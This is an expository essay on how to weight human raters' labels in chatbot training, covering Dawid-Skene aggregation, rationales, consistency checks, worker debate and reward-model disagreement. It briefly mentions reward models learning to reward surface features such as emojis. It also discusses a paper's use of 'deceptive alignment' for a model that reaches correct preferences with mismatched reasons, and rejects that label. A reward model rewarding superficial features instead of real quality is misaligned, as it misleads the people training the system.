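Raters choose labels rather than estimate quantities, so a developer would have to adapt the method. Raters could state a probability with each label, and the developer could check on gold questions whether labels given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

The test questions also have to resemble the work. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, forecasters took a political quiz and rated their confidence in each answer. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the share of correct answers correlated with forecasting accuracy at about .10, and overconfidence on the quiz correlated with forecasting error at about .15. Neither measure was much help in identifying who could forecast politics.

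### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If there are no known answers, agreement can be a good substitute for past accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein measured the squared distance between each person's forecasts and the crowd's on half of their questions. Those who stayed close to the crowd tended to be more accurate on the other half, with a correlation of .60. That is not far below the .74 for past accuracy, and agreement can be measured without knowing the outcomes.

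The standard way to turn agreement into weights is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater with those guesses to estimate how often the rater errs.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more influence to raters with lower error rates.
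4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In an invented example, raters D, E and F label the same 100 answers safe or harmful. They all agree on 47. D is outvoted on 11, E on 21 and F on 21. For simplicity, suppose half the answers are harmful and each rater is as likely to miss a harmful answer as to flag a safe one.

Majority vote supplies the first guess. Measured against it, D is right on 89 answers and E and F on 79 each. Now take the 11 answers on which D stands alone. Either D is right and the others are both wrong, or the reverse:

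$$0.89 \times 0.21 \times 0.21 = 0.039, \qquad 0.11 \times 0.79 \times 0.79 = 0.069.$$

D's chance of being right is therefore 0.039/(0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. In the next round D gets 36% credit for each of those answers instead of none, and E and F get 64% instead of full credit. Their estimated accuracy drops to 75%, which raises D's chance to 46%. It reaches 50% in the third round and settles at 78%, so the method overturns the majority on all 11 answers. By then D's estimated accuracy is 95% and the others' is 70%.

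The result makes sense if errors are independent. Two raters who are each wrong 30% of the time will then both be wrong on about 9 answers in 100, which accounts for most of the 11 cases in which E and F side against D.

The full method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label, so it can correct for a rater who flags too much as harmful but rarely misses anything. These separate rates can matter more than overall accuracy. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a test with simulated raters in which Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote, while giving each rater a single reliability weight hardly helped. The simulated raters erred independently, as the method assumes, so the gain might be smaller with real raters.

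Votes alone determine the error rates only up to a swap of the answers, as *BayesPath* (2026) explains in applying the method to an AI system that reads tissue slides. In the example, accuracies of 5%, 30% and 30% would fit the votes just as well as 95%, 70% and 70% if every true label were reversed. Starting from the majority avoids this as long as most raters are better than chance. A few gold questions are a safer starting point. For *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset for testing models on video and sound, the researchers fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used each rater's errors on it as the initial estimates.

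The method also assumes that items fall into distinct classes. Harmfulness and helpfulness are often matters of degree, and *AGORA* (2026) proves that in such cases the method can retain some error no matter how many items it has.

### Reliability weights in chatbot training

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use Dawid and Skene's method on preference labels. They allow three true labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A rater's reliability is the average rate at which they recognise each one. Comparisons that come out as ties are dropped, and the rest receive a weight that rises with agreement. Let $P$ be the reliability-weighted share of votes for the first answer among raters who took a side. Then

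$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad \text{weight} = \tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. $P$ depends only on how reliable the raters are relative to each other, so five unreliable raters who agree produce the same weight of 0.88 as five reliable ones.

Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 was 43.7% with ordinary training and 46.6% with the new method. Removing the labels that raters were least confident about gave 45.2%. But with a Qwen model and the same training method, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

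It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which raters are better. The share of comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%, so the model may have benefited from the removal of close comparisons. Huang and colleagues also tested the method on data from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify raters. They used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater, and most results still improved. They found systematic differences in how the positions were scored, but a gain without real identities is weak evidence that the method can tell good raters from bad ones.

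Another difficulty is that some raters get the hardest items. Huang and colleagues write that their estimates account for this, but their model has no term for how hard an item is. An extension called GLAD includes one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's probability of a correct label as $\sigma(\alpha\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the rater's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the item is.

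### Asking the same question twice

A developer can also check how consistent each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating items, rewording them, changing the order of presentation, and asking about different items that depend on the same value. One rater in their data scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored two nearly identical requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Repeating 5% of the items adds about 5% to the cost, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

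Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed 11.3% of majority verdicts in their appendix, but they give the figure as 18.6%. The result rests on one dataset, *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure seems to combine the two, which add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

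Even that is probably higher than it would be on ordinary data. Li and colleagues chose borderline cases, and 64% of the prompts came from the middle three of eleven harm levels. Any two small groups of raters can reach opposite verdicts on such prompts.

The filter also didn't use repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and counted raters as consistent if their scores varied little within a theme compared with random sets of their own scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who scores everything about self-harm at 90 would look consistent, while one who gives 10 to a question about avoiding risks and 90 to a request for methods would not. Some of the reversed verdicts may therefore reflect the difference between judging by topic and judging by severity.

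### Raters with no record

All these methods have trouble with new raters. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found a group of raters with reliability below 0.4, mainly people who had labelled so few items that their estimates were still unstable. A developer who used those estimates would penalise these people for being new. Questionnaires are unlikely to help, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency.

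The usual remedy is to start everyone at a plausible value and let the record gradually replace it. If the starting estimate is $m$, and the developer gives it as much weight as $k$ gold questions, then a rater with $c$ correct answers out of $n$ has an estimated accuracy of

$$\hat a = \frac{k\,m + c}{k+n}.$$

*VGGSounder* did something similar for in-house experts with no history, crediting them with the equivalent of 50 correct labels. A rationale score could supply $m$. Suppose a new rater's first rationales suggest an accuracy of 75%, and $k$ is 20. If the rater then gets 12 of 20 gold questions right, the estimate falls to 67.5%. After 60 correct answers out of 100, it is 62.5%, and the rationales have little effect.

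This is the strongest case for using rationales alongside a record, but it is temporary. To choose $m$ and $k$, the developer would also need to know how well rationale scores had predicted earlier raters' accuracy, and measuring that requires gold questions.

### Items on which experts disagree

Gold questions are scarcest for hard items, where they would be most useful, because they need undisputed answers and items with undisputed answers tend to be easy. Doing well on easy items may be a poor predictor of doing well on hard ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items.

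Repeating items can check raters even when there is no agreed answer, but people can be consistently wrong or consistently answer a different question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and both would pass every repeat test. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria.

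Rationales could provide some of the same information for every rater at much lower cost. If a rater keeps justifying their choices by how kind an answer sounds, the developer can see that they are judging kindness and decide whether that is the intended standard. A single quality score would lose this information, because two raters who use different standards might explain themselves equally well.

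### Errors that most raters share

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. *ExeCRE* (2026), which uses the method to rank computer-written code, states this assumption explicitly. It often fails when raters have similar backgrounds or have read the same flawed instructions.

Suppose D, E and F now label 100 medical answers, 20 of which omit a dangerous drug interaction. D knows about the interaction and labels every answer correctly. E and F don't know about it, so they call those 20 answers safe and outvote D, though all three agree on the other 80. Measured against the majority, D is 80% accurate and E and F are 100% accurate, when the true figures are the reverse. Repeating the steps doesn't correct this, because E and F have no recorded errors that would reduce their weight. More labels of the same kind would only make the wrong answer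 look more certain. Huang and colleagues' formula would then give the 20 disputed comparisons less weight, but the model would still be trained on the wrong labels for them.

Gold questions on drug interactions would expose the error if the developer knew to include them. Otherwise, D's rationales may be the only sign of it. If twenty explanations named the same interaction and forty didn't mention it, the developer could look up that interaction.

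It is more doubtful that a score would pick D out automatically. The EQM score is better at spotting poor judges than excellent ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a similar but weaker tendency when judges are scored by closeness to the crowd, and warn that this measure may miss accurate people with unusual views. A language model that didn't know about the interaction might also rate E's confident, orderly explanation higher.

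## The case for using reasons to check labels, not to rank raters

A developer can look up the drug interaction named in D's explanations without scoring D's reasoning or deciding how far to trust D on other subjects. On a third view, developers should collect reasons for this kind of check. Reasons help people find and correct faulty labels, and they can also help train models, but they shouldn't affect how much weight any rater's feedback gets.

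Weighting by reasons works only if better reasons tend to accompany better labels. Using reasons to check labels requires only that a reader can compare a reason with the item and see whether it holds. For example, a reviewer could check Rater B's claims about ibuprofen in a drug reference. The reviewer might still call the answer safe, but that decision would depend on the drugs rather than on how well B writes. The drawback is that someone has to read the reasons and check them.

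### Asking for evidence with each label

Simply asking for a reason may improve the label. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) tested this on web search in *Why Is That Relevant?*, and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) describe the work more fully in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. In one version of the task, they only gave a rating on a four-point scale. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support the rating. Because workers copied this text instead of writing it, a program could check that it came from the page.

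Each version collected five judgements on each of 700 pages. A third version, in which one worker gave a rating and a passage and four others reviewed them, brought the total to 10,500 judgements. The researchers compared these with relevance ratings from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. The table shows how often the workers correctly judged whether a page was relevant.

| Version of the task | Fewest workers | Five workers, majority vote |
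|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% (one worker) | 84% |
| Rating and passage | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
| Rating and passage, outlying passages removed | – | 96% |
| Rating and passage, then review | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% |

The researchers ignored the passages when they calculated the rise from 65% to 80%, so it came from the request alone. Kutlu and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task properly, so guessing no longer saves time. Asking for reasons can sometimes distort judgements, but it doesn't seem to have done so here.

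Workers who completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds on average when they had to supply a passage and 27 when they didn't. They made up 8% of the workers but did about half the work. They were much slower at first, and their times fell more gradually when they had to supply passages. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues (2007), highlighting the words that supported a label roughly doubled the labeling time.

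The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Workers chose their own tasks, and both versions paid five cents, so people in a hurry may have avoided the version that looked like more work. The published figures are also not fully consistent. Since 54% of the pages were relevant, a vote that was right 84% of the time should have a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of at least 0.65 with the TREC ratings, but Kutlu and colleagues report 0.51. They also mention an image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which asking for free-form explanations did not by itself improve accuracy. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually write free-form explanations too.

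### Comparing and reviewing the passages

The researchers also used the passages to remove bad labels. They expected accurate workers to choose similar passages, so a program scored the similarity of every pair of passages for a page from 0 to 1. It rounded the highest score down to the nearest tenth to set a cutoff, then kept only the labels whose passages scored at least that high with another worker's. For example, if the closest pair scored 0.87, the cutoff would be 0.8, and a worker whose passage scored no higher than 0.6 with any other would lose their vote on that page. This filtering raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 92% to 96%.

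The filter effectively gives each label a weight of 1 or 0, so it can catch an occasional slip by a good worker. But Kutlu and colleagues expected workers to choose the same passages partly because they would take the first suitable one on the page, so someone who read further and found better evidence might look like an outlier. The gain did not hold up in a larger study with about 25,000 judgements, *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), where the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy.

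That larger study found a more promising use for the passages. Kutlu and colleagues examined cases in which the crowd disagreed with the original TREC assessors and concluded that many of the disagreements came from the assessors' errors. Similarly, a rater who gives evidence for a different answer can expose a mistake in a gold question.

Direct review worked well in the original experiment. Reviewers saw the page along with the first worker's rating and passage. In the pilot study, for example, a worker judging pages for relevance to dog adoption rated one "definitely not relevant" but copied a passage saying that the dogs listed there all needed a new home. The reviewer changed the rating to "definitely relevant". The worker had probably clicked the wrong button, which nobody could have seen from the rating alone.

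The first worker was wrong on 22% of pages. Review reduced this to 4% without making any correct rating wrong. These figures match the result for four reviewers. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, about the same as for five workers who gave ratings without passages.

Raters can copy a passage to show that a page is relevant, but no passage can show that the rest of the page contains nothing relevant. Some workers who rated pages as irrelevant just entered "N/A". Rater B's objection to the ibuprofen answer is also about something missing, in this case a question the chatbot didn't ask. Raters can't quote an omission, so safety labels need explanations in the rater's own words, which are harder for a program to check.

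### Letting workers argue

A developer can show reasons to the other workers instead of sending them to a reviewer. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. The rules were fiddly. For instance, holding national office counted as evidence of having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as having lived there. Workers answered, justified their answer in their own words, read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and then decided whether to change their minds.

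Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time. Those who also wrote justifications were right 66% of the time before they read any counterargument and 71% afterwards. More than half of the gain therefore came before workers read each other's arguments, although Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out differences between the workers who stayed in each group.

Arguments could also mislead people. In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues later wrote some better-written arguments themselves. Workers who read these changed their answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but those who changed were no more likely to end up with the right answer.

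Drapeau and colleagues then used a readability formula to select workers who wrote unusually complex justifications on at least four of five practice questions. After reading counterarguments, these workers were right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for everyone. But their first answers were right only 63% of the time, no better than the 66% for the whole group, so giving those answers extra weight would not have helped. These workers seemed to respond well to arguments but not to judge especially well alone, which fits the lack of a significant correlation with initial accuracy in *Cicero*.

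The full system combined arguments, selection and an aggregation method in the style of Dawid and Skene. It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 64% for the aggregation method on plain answers at the same cost and 58% for majority vote. Hiring more workers to give plain answers never raised accuracy above 65%, because most people made the same mistakes, which written arguments helped to correct.

The test has a serious flaw, though. Drapeau and colleagues used the 20 hardest sentences for which the right answer was "yes". A worker who became more willing to say "yes" for any reason would have looked more accurate, so the experiment can't show whether arguments would work as well when the right answer was "no".

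*Cicero* replaced the single counterargument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a version of the *MicroTalk* procedure. This experiment's 23 sentences drew on the same 20, so it largely shares the flaw. A second experiment, which avoids the flaw, asked workers to choose, from seven to ten words, the one related to a positive clue and unrelated to any negative clue. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, but the experiment had only 12 participants and seven questions.

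Arguing about a sentence in a live chat took a worker 225 seconds on average, while reading and answering one counterargument took 14 seconds. These chats would be too expensive for every label in a large dataset, but they could be worthwhile for a few hundred disputed gold questions, since a mistake in one gold question affects the measured accuracy of many raters.

### Separating mistakes from disagreement

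Debate is less suitable when both answers are reasonable. Schaekermann (2018) points out that earlier work on argument among crowd workers mostly assumed that people could resolve every disagreement. On a borderline safety label, raters might agree only because one of them gave up.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to remove mistakes while keeping legitimate disagreement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each one they gave. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

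The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation. In one item, the first statement is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators judged that the second could be true or false, because the text gives no maximum price. Another chose "false" and explained that the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On rereading, that annotator rejected the explanation, so "false" counted as an error. Two of the other three annotators found the explanation acceptable, so a rule based on the majority of colleagues would have kept the label.

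After the annotators reconsidered their judgments, 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or 15%, were dropped. Items still had 1.5 labels on average, so a good deal of disagreement remained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. Higher agreement doesn't show that the remaining labels are correct, because removing labels that people reject usually raises agreement, and someone who misunderstands a word may misunderstand it the same way a month later.

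The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors. They used GPT-4 to estimate how likely each explanation was to make sense. Of the 100 labels it rated most doubtful, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Using fellow annotators' judgements instead found 47. But starting with the labels that the fewest annotators had chosen found 42, and nobody had to read an explanation.

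The best ranking also ignored the explanations. It ordered labels by how many annotators chose them and broke ties using the probability that a small language model gave each label during training. It scored 50.4% on a measure of how near the top the errors came, where 100% is perfect. Colleagues' judgements scored 46.5% and GPT-4 alone 31.3%. On this dataset, explanations were essential for deciding what counted as an error, but a developer could find many of the errors more cheaply without them.

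A developer who collects reasons to check labels can still use them to compare raters later. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reuses both rounds of this data because they make it possible to estimate lasting differences between annotators and each item's difficulty.

### Turning explanations into scores

Raters sometimes notice the same fault but give it different scores. One may call an answer incomplete if it leaves out a date, while another reserves that rating for more serious gaps. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to correct for this. Eight crowd workers rated answers, most of them written by AI systems, to questions about news articles. They used a four-step scale from complete to missing all the relevant information, and explained each rating in their own words. ChatGPT then used the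 rating, the explanation and the article to produce a score from 0 to 100.

The researchers measured agreement between two workers with Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of answer pairs that both workers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 if they always agree on the order and 0 if they agree and disagree equally often.

Rescaling hardly changed average agreement on all the data, which rose from 0.33 to 0.35. Most answers were good, however, and workers often agreed that they were complete. When the researchers left out the answers that both workers in a pair had called complete, rescaling raised average agreement from −0.03 to 0.15. Agreement improved for 26 of the 28 pairs, by 0.2 on average, and fell slightly for the other two. In a later version of the paper, rescaling left agreement between workers about the same but brought their scores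 closer to those of experts.

The later result is more relevant to accuracy, because rescaling with a model can make people's scores agree on a bad value. In one example, the question was how long it would take to find out whether some newly discovered planets could support life. The AI system correctly answered that the article gave no timeline, but added a telescope launch date that was not in the article. Five workers rated the answer anywhere from complete to missing everything, and most of them commented on the date or the outside information. After rescaling, four of the five scores were 0, which is close agreement but harsh for an answer whose main point was right.

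ChatGPT can also replace the workers' opinions with its own. When Wadhwa and colleagues let it see the answer under review, agreement rose to 0.38, the highest of any version. They rejected this version as cheating because the model was probably judging the answer instead of converting the workers' comments into scores. A developer who chose a method only by its agreement score would have picked this version.

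### Training models on reasons

A reward model trained only on preference labels can learn to reward headings or emojis, even if raters chose the answers containing them for their accuracy. Zaidan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in 2007 by having people highlight the words that showed whether a film review was positive, so that a program could learn which words mattered.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to preference labels using generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing an answer instead of returning only a number. The human reasons were the justifications in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. GPT-5 split each justification into separate points and removed vague ones.

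For testing, the researchers kept examples with three to seven human points. Each model under test listed its five main reasons for preferring an answer, and another language model matched them with the human points. Each reason could match at most one point, so a broad remark could not earn credit several times. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that a model's reasons matched.

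Among 19 models, the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human reviewer noted that the worse answer left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while the better one didn't mention playing in advance. Both models chose the better answer, but o3 found three of the reviewer's four points, while o3-mini found none and instead praised the emojis and clear labels.

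Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes an AI system that behaves well to hide different goals. Their evidence shows only that a model can agree with people about an answer while giving different reasons, and nothing in it suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

They then trained a reward model to match both the human choice and the human reasons. Let $n$ be the number of human points, and let $m_k$ be 1 if the model's $k$th reason matches one of them and 0 if it doesn't. Let $P_k$ be the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If the model picks the same answer as the human, its reward is

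$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\,m_k,$$

and otherwise the reward is zero. Suppose the human made four points and the model's first and third reasons match. The reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If the same two reasons came fourth and fifth, it would be 0.16. The model therefore learns to put the reasons people care about first.

Compared with training on choices alone, this raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, two tests of how well models judge answers. It also raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%. When the researchers used the reward model to train a chatbot, its creative writing results improved by 7%. These gains came from using the content of the reasons, without estimating which raters were better.

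Matching human reasons is only an approximate test of good judgement, though. NVIDIA's raters had one or two sentences to justify a choice, so a model could find a real fault that the rater had no room to mention and get no credit for it. The method also depends on the label being right. If a rater chose the worse answer, a model gets no reward for choosing the better one, and gets the highest reward for repeating the rater's mistake and the reasons given for it.

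## The case for counting raters equally

Weighting raters by their reasons or their records makes sense only if a label can be right or wrong, and some labels don't seem to be either. A rater who prefers the shorter of two poems is reporting a taste, and one who says how much risk a chatbot should take with strangers' health is doing something closer to voting. A developer who gave either of them more weight for a well-written rationale would be treating the label as if it could be right or wrong, and might also be unfair to people who write less well.

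### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three models of what raters contribute, called extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every answer. A label is right if the designers would have given it, and they can overrule any they disagree with. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Weighting raters is reasonable under this model, but the weight should depend on how well each rater applies the designers' standard. A rationale helps if it shows which instruction the rater was following. Weighting by general reasoning skill could do harm, because it would give more weight to a rater who argued well against company policy.

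When feedback is treated as evidence, raters provide information the designers don't already have. Sometimes that information is factual, such as whether a dose is correct. In those cases, Coyne thinks developers should favour raters with relevant expertise and may exclude the rest, so weighting by reasons is legitimate if good reasons tend to accompany accurate labels.

Raters' judgments can also be evidence of what a community believes or values, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. The developer is then running something like an opinion poll, and weighting by eloquence distorts it. Suppose 100 people judge whether an answer is offensive. Forty belong to one group, and 80% of them say yes, compared with 35% of the other 60. Counted equally, 53% say yes. If the group's members write plainer rationales and get half weight, the figure falls to 46%, so the weighting alone changes the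 majority verdict from yes to no.

Under authority, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind the developer because of who the members are, however well they argue. One example is jury learning, a 2022 method that lets a developer choose which groups of raters decide a question and in what proportions. Raters shouldn't get more weight for giving better reasons, just as voters don't get extra votes for arguing well. Other unequal weights might be acceptable, and Coyne allows for weighting by group membership when a majority and a minority have very different preferences.

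However, the authority model is hard to apply to most existing data. Coyne argues that raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Contractors hired for their availability or test scores are not such a sample. It would be hard to call their labels votes, though they might still be evidence or extensions of the designers' views.

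Coyne thinks authority and evidence can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Jurors' reasons matter a great deal because they can persuade other jurors, but each juror still has one vote. Developers could do the same by showing raters each other's rationales, as Drapeau and colleagues did, and then counting the final labels equally.

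### The ibuprofen answer under each model

Rater A called the ibuprofen answer safe because a standard dose is low risk for most people, while Rater B called it harmful because the chatbot didn't ask about the user's blood pressure tablets.

Under extension, the right label depends on what the developer wants. If its policy requires chatbots to ask about other medicines before recommending a drug, B's label is right, and B's rationale shows that B applied the policy. If the policy is to give standard advice and refer people to a doctor, A's label is right. The developer could settle this by deciding which policy it wants, without weighting the raters.

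Under the evidence model, B is reporting a fact about drug interactions. Coyne lists the accuracy of medication doses as a typical case for this model, and it would make sense to give more weight to a rater who knows the pharmacology. But A's facts are also correct. Even if both raters accepted that one user in 500 would come to harm, they could still disagree about whether that makes the answer harmful, and knowing more pharmacology wouldn't settle the disagreement.

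If the developer wants to know what the public thinks of that risk, A and B are members of a sample. If it has asked a representative panel to set the limit, they are voters. B's knowledge of kidneys doesn't entitle B to a larger share of the decision in either case, though it might well change A's mind.

A single safety label therefore mixes at least two questions. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements and handling each part under the model that suits it. For the ibuprofen answer, a developer could first ask raters whether the chatbot left out an interaction that matters, and weight their labels by expertise or checked reasons. It could then tell a separate panel how often the omission would hurt someone, ask whether that risk is acceptable, and count the panel's answers equally.

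### How much disagreement is error

If most disagreements come from carelessness, counting raters equally wastes information about who was careful. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from signal, which arises when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. The boundary depends partly on the task. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, the same text can be ambiguous under one set of instructions and clear under another.

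*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why raters disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, excluding cases where no rater had a strong preference. The researchers identified ten causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset and tested the list on 50 more. They concluded that factors such as length, technical level and vague requests influenced over 75% of disagreements. Length was a factor in 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

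Errors in the chatbots' answers played a part in 14% and 24% of cases. Some raters may have missed those errors, while others noticed them and thought they didn't matter much. These figures are the closest the study comes to a rate of rater error, but they are rough because a disagreement could have several causes, which the researchers had to infer. When two researchers classified the same cases, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.6.

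Developers can count raters equally without reducing their labels to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every rater's label and had them predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing comparisons where raters disagreed from those where they agreed, so a developer could use them to find disagreements without deciding who was right.

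Some labels express no view at all, which is a problem for equal counting too. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into genuine preferences, preferences people make up on the spot, products of a badly designed question, and "non-attitudes", which people give only because someone asked. The last idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. But they identify non-attitudes by checking whether people answer consistently, which has little to do with eloquence, since someone can have a firm preference and be unable to explain it.

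### Eight reward models against the raters

Other researchers put the amount of unreliable data higher. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the preference labels that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic against eight highly ranked reward models. In 7.1% of comparisons, none of the models agreed with the human label, and in another 18.7% only one to three did, which together make up over 25% of the dataset. That share was 39% for comparisons about harmlessness and 21% for those about helpfulness.

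To find out why, three annotators judged 160 of the comparisons again and explained their choices. Unlike the original raters, they could say that both answers were good or both were bad. Yeh and colleagues then traced the unreliable cases to six sources.

| Source of unreliability | No model agreed with the label, nor did most annotators | Annotators called both answers bad | Annotators disagreed with each other |
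|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Request that depends on personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one example of a clear mistake, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the rater preferred an answer that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Such mistakes account for 64% of the cases in the first column. Even if that share held for every comparison on which no model agreed with the rater, clear mistakes of this kind would make up less than 5% of the dataset. Clear mistakes could also occur elsewhere, but they were rare among the cases on which the annotators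 disagreed with each other.

No weighting scheme could fix the cases in the middle column. If both answers explain how to cheat in an exam, a rater who must choose the less harmful one is more or less guessing, and a good rationale doesn't make the guess informative. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting raters say that both answers are bad.

The 25% figure is also weak evidence that the raters were wrong. If neither answer is better and eight models each pick one independently at random, three or fewer will agree with the rater 36% of the time. Real models are not independent. If all eight had learned to favor long answers, none would agree with a rater who preferred a short one, however good the choice was. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not match what people really prefer.

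Reward models also predict a clear preference when people don't have one. Zhang and colleagues tested a leading reward model on MultiPref. When no rater rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. When most raters called the comparison a tie, the average was still 76%. So when a rater's choice conflicts with a model's confident prediction, people may be evenly divided on that comparison.

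Some evidence supports the committee. The more models agreed with an original label, the more often the new annotators did too. Yeh and colleagues also reversed the labels that no model agreed with and removed the harmlessness comparisons with low agreement. A chatbot trained on the resulting data beat or tied with one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. But GPT-4o judged the responses, and it may share some of the committee's preferences.

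### Writers who lose marks for style

Even where labels have right answers, a score for reasons may partly measure how someone writes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested this in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* by rewriting 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay subjects. One version had grammatical errors, one used informal language and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The language models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 then graded the answers out of 10, with instructions to ignore style.

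Informal language lowered essay scores by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.90. Style made little difference in mathematics and programming, where the model could check the answer. A rationale for a safety label is more like a short essay, so the essay penalties are probably the relevant ones. The experiment was small, with 20 questions per subject, and the researchers wrote the answers themselves.

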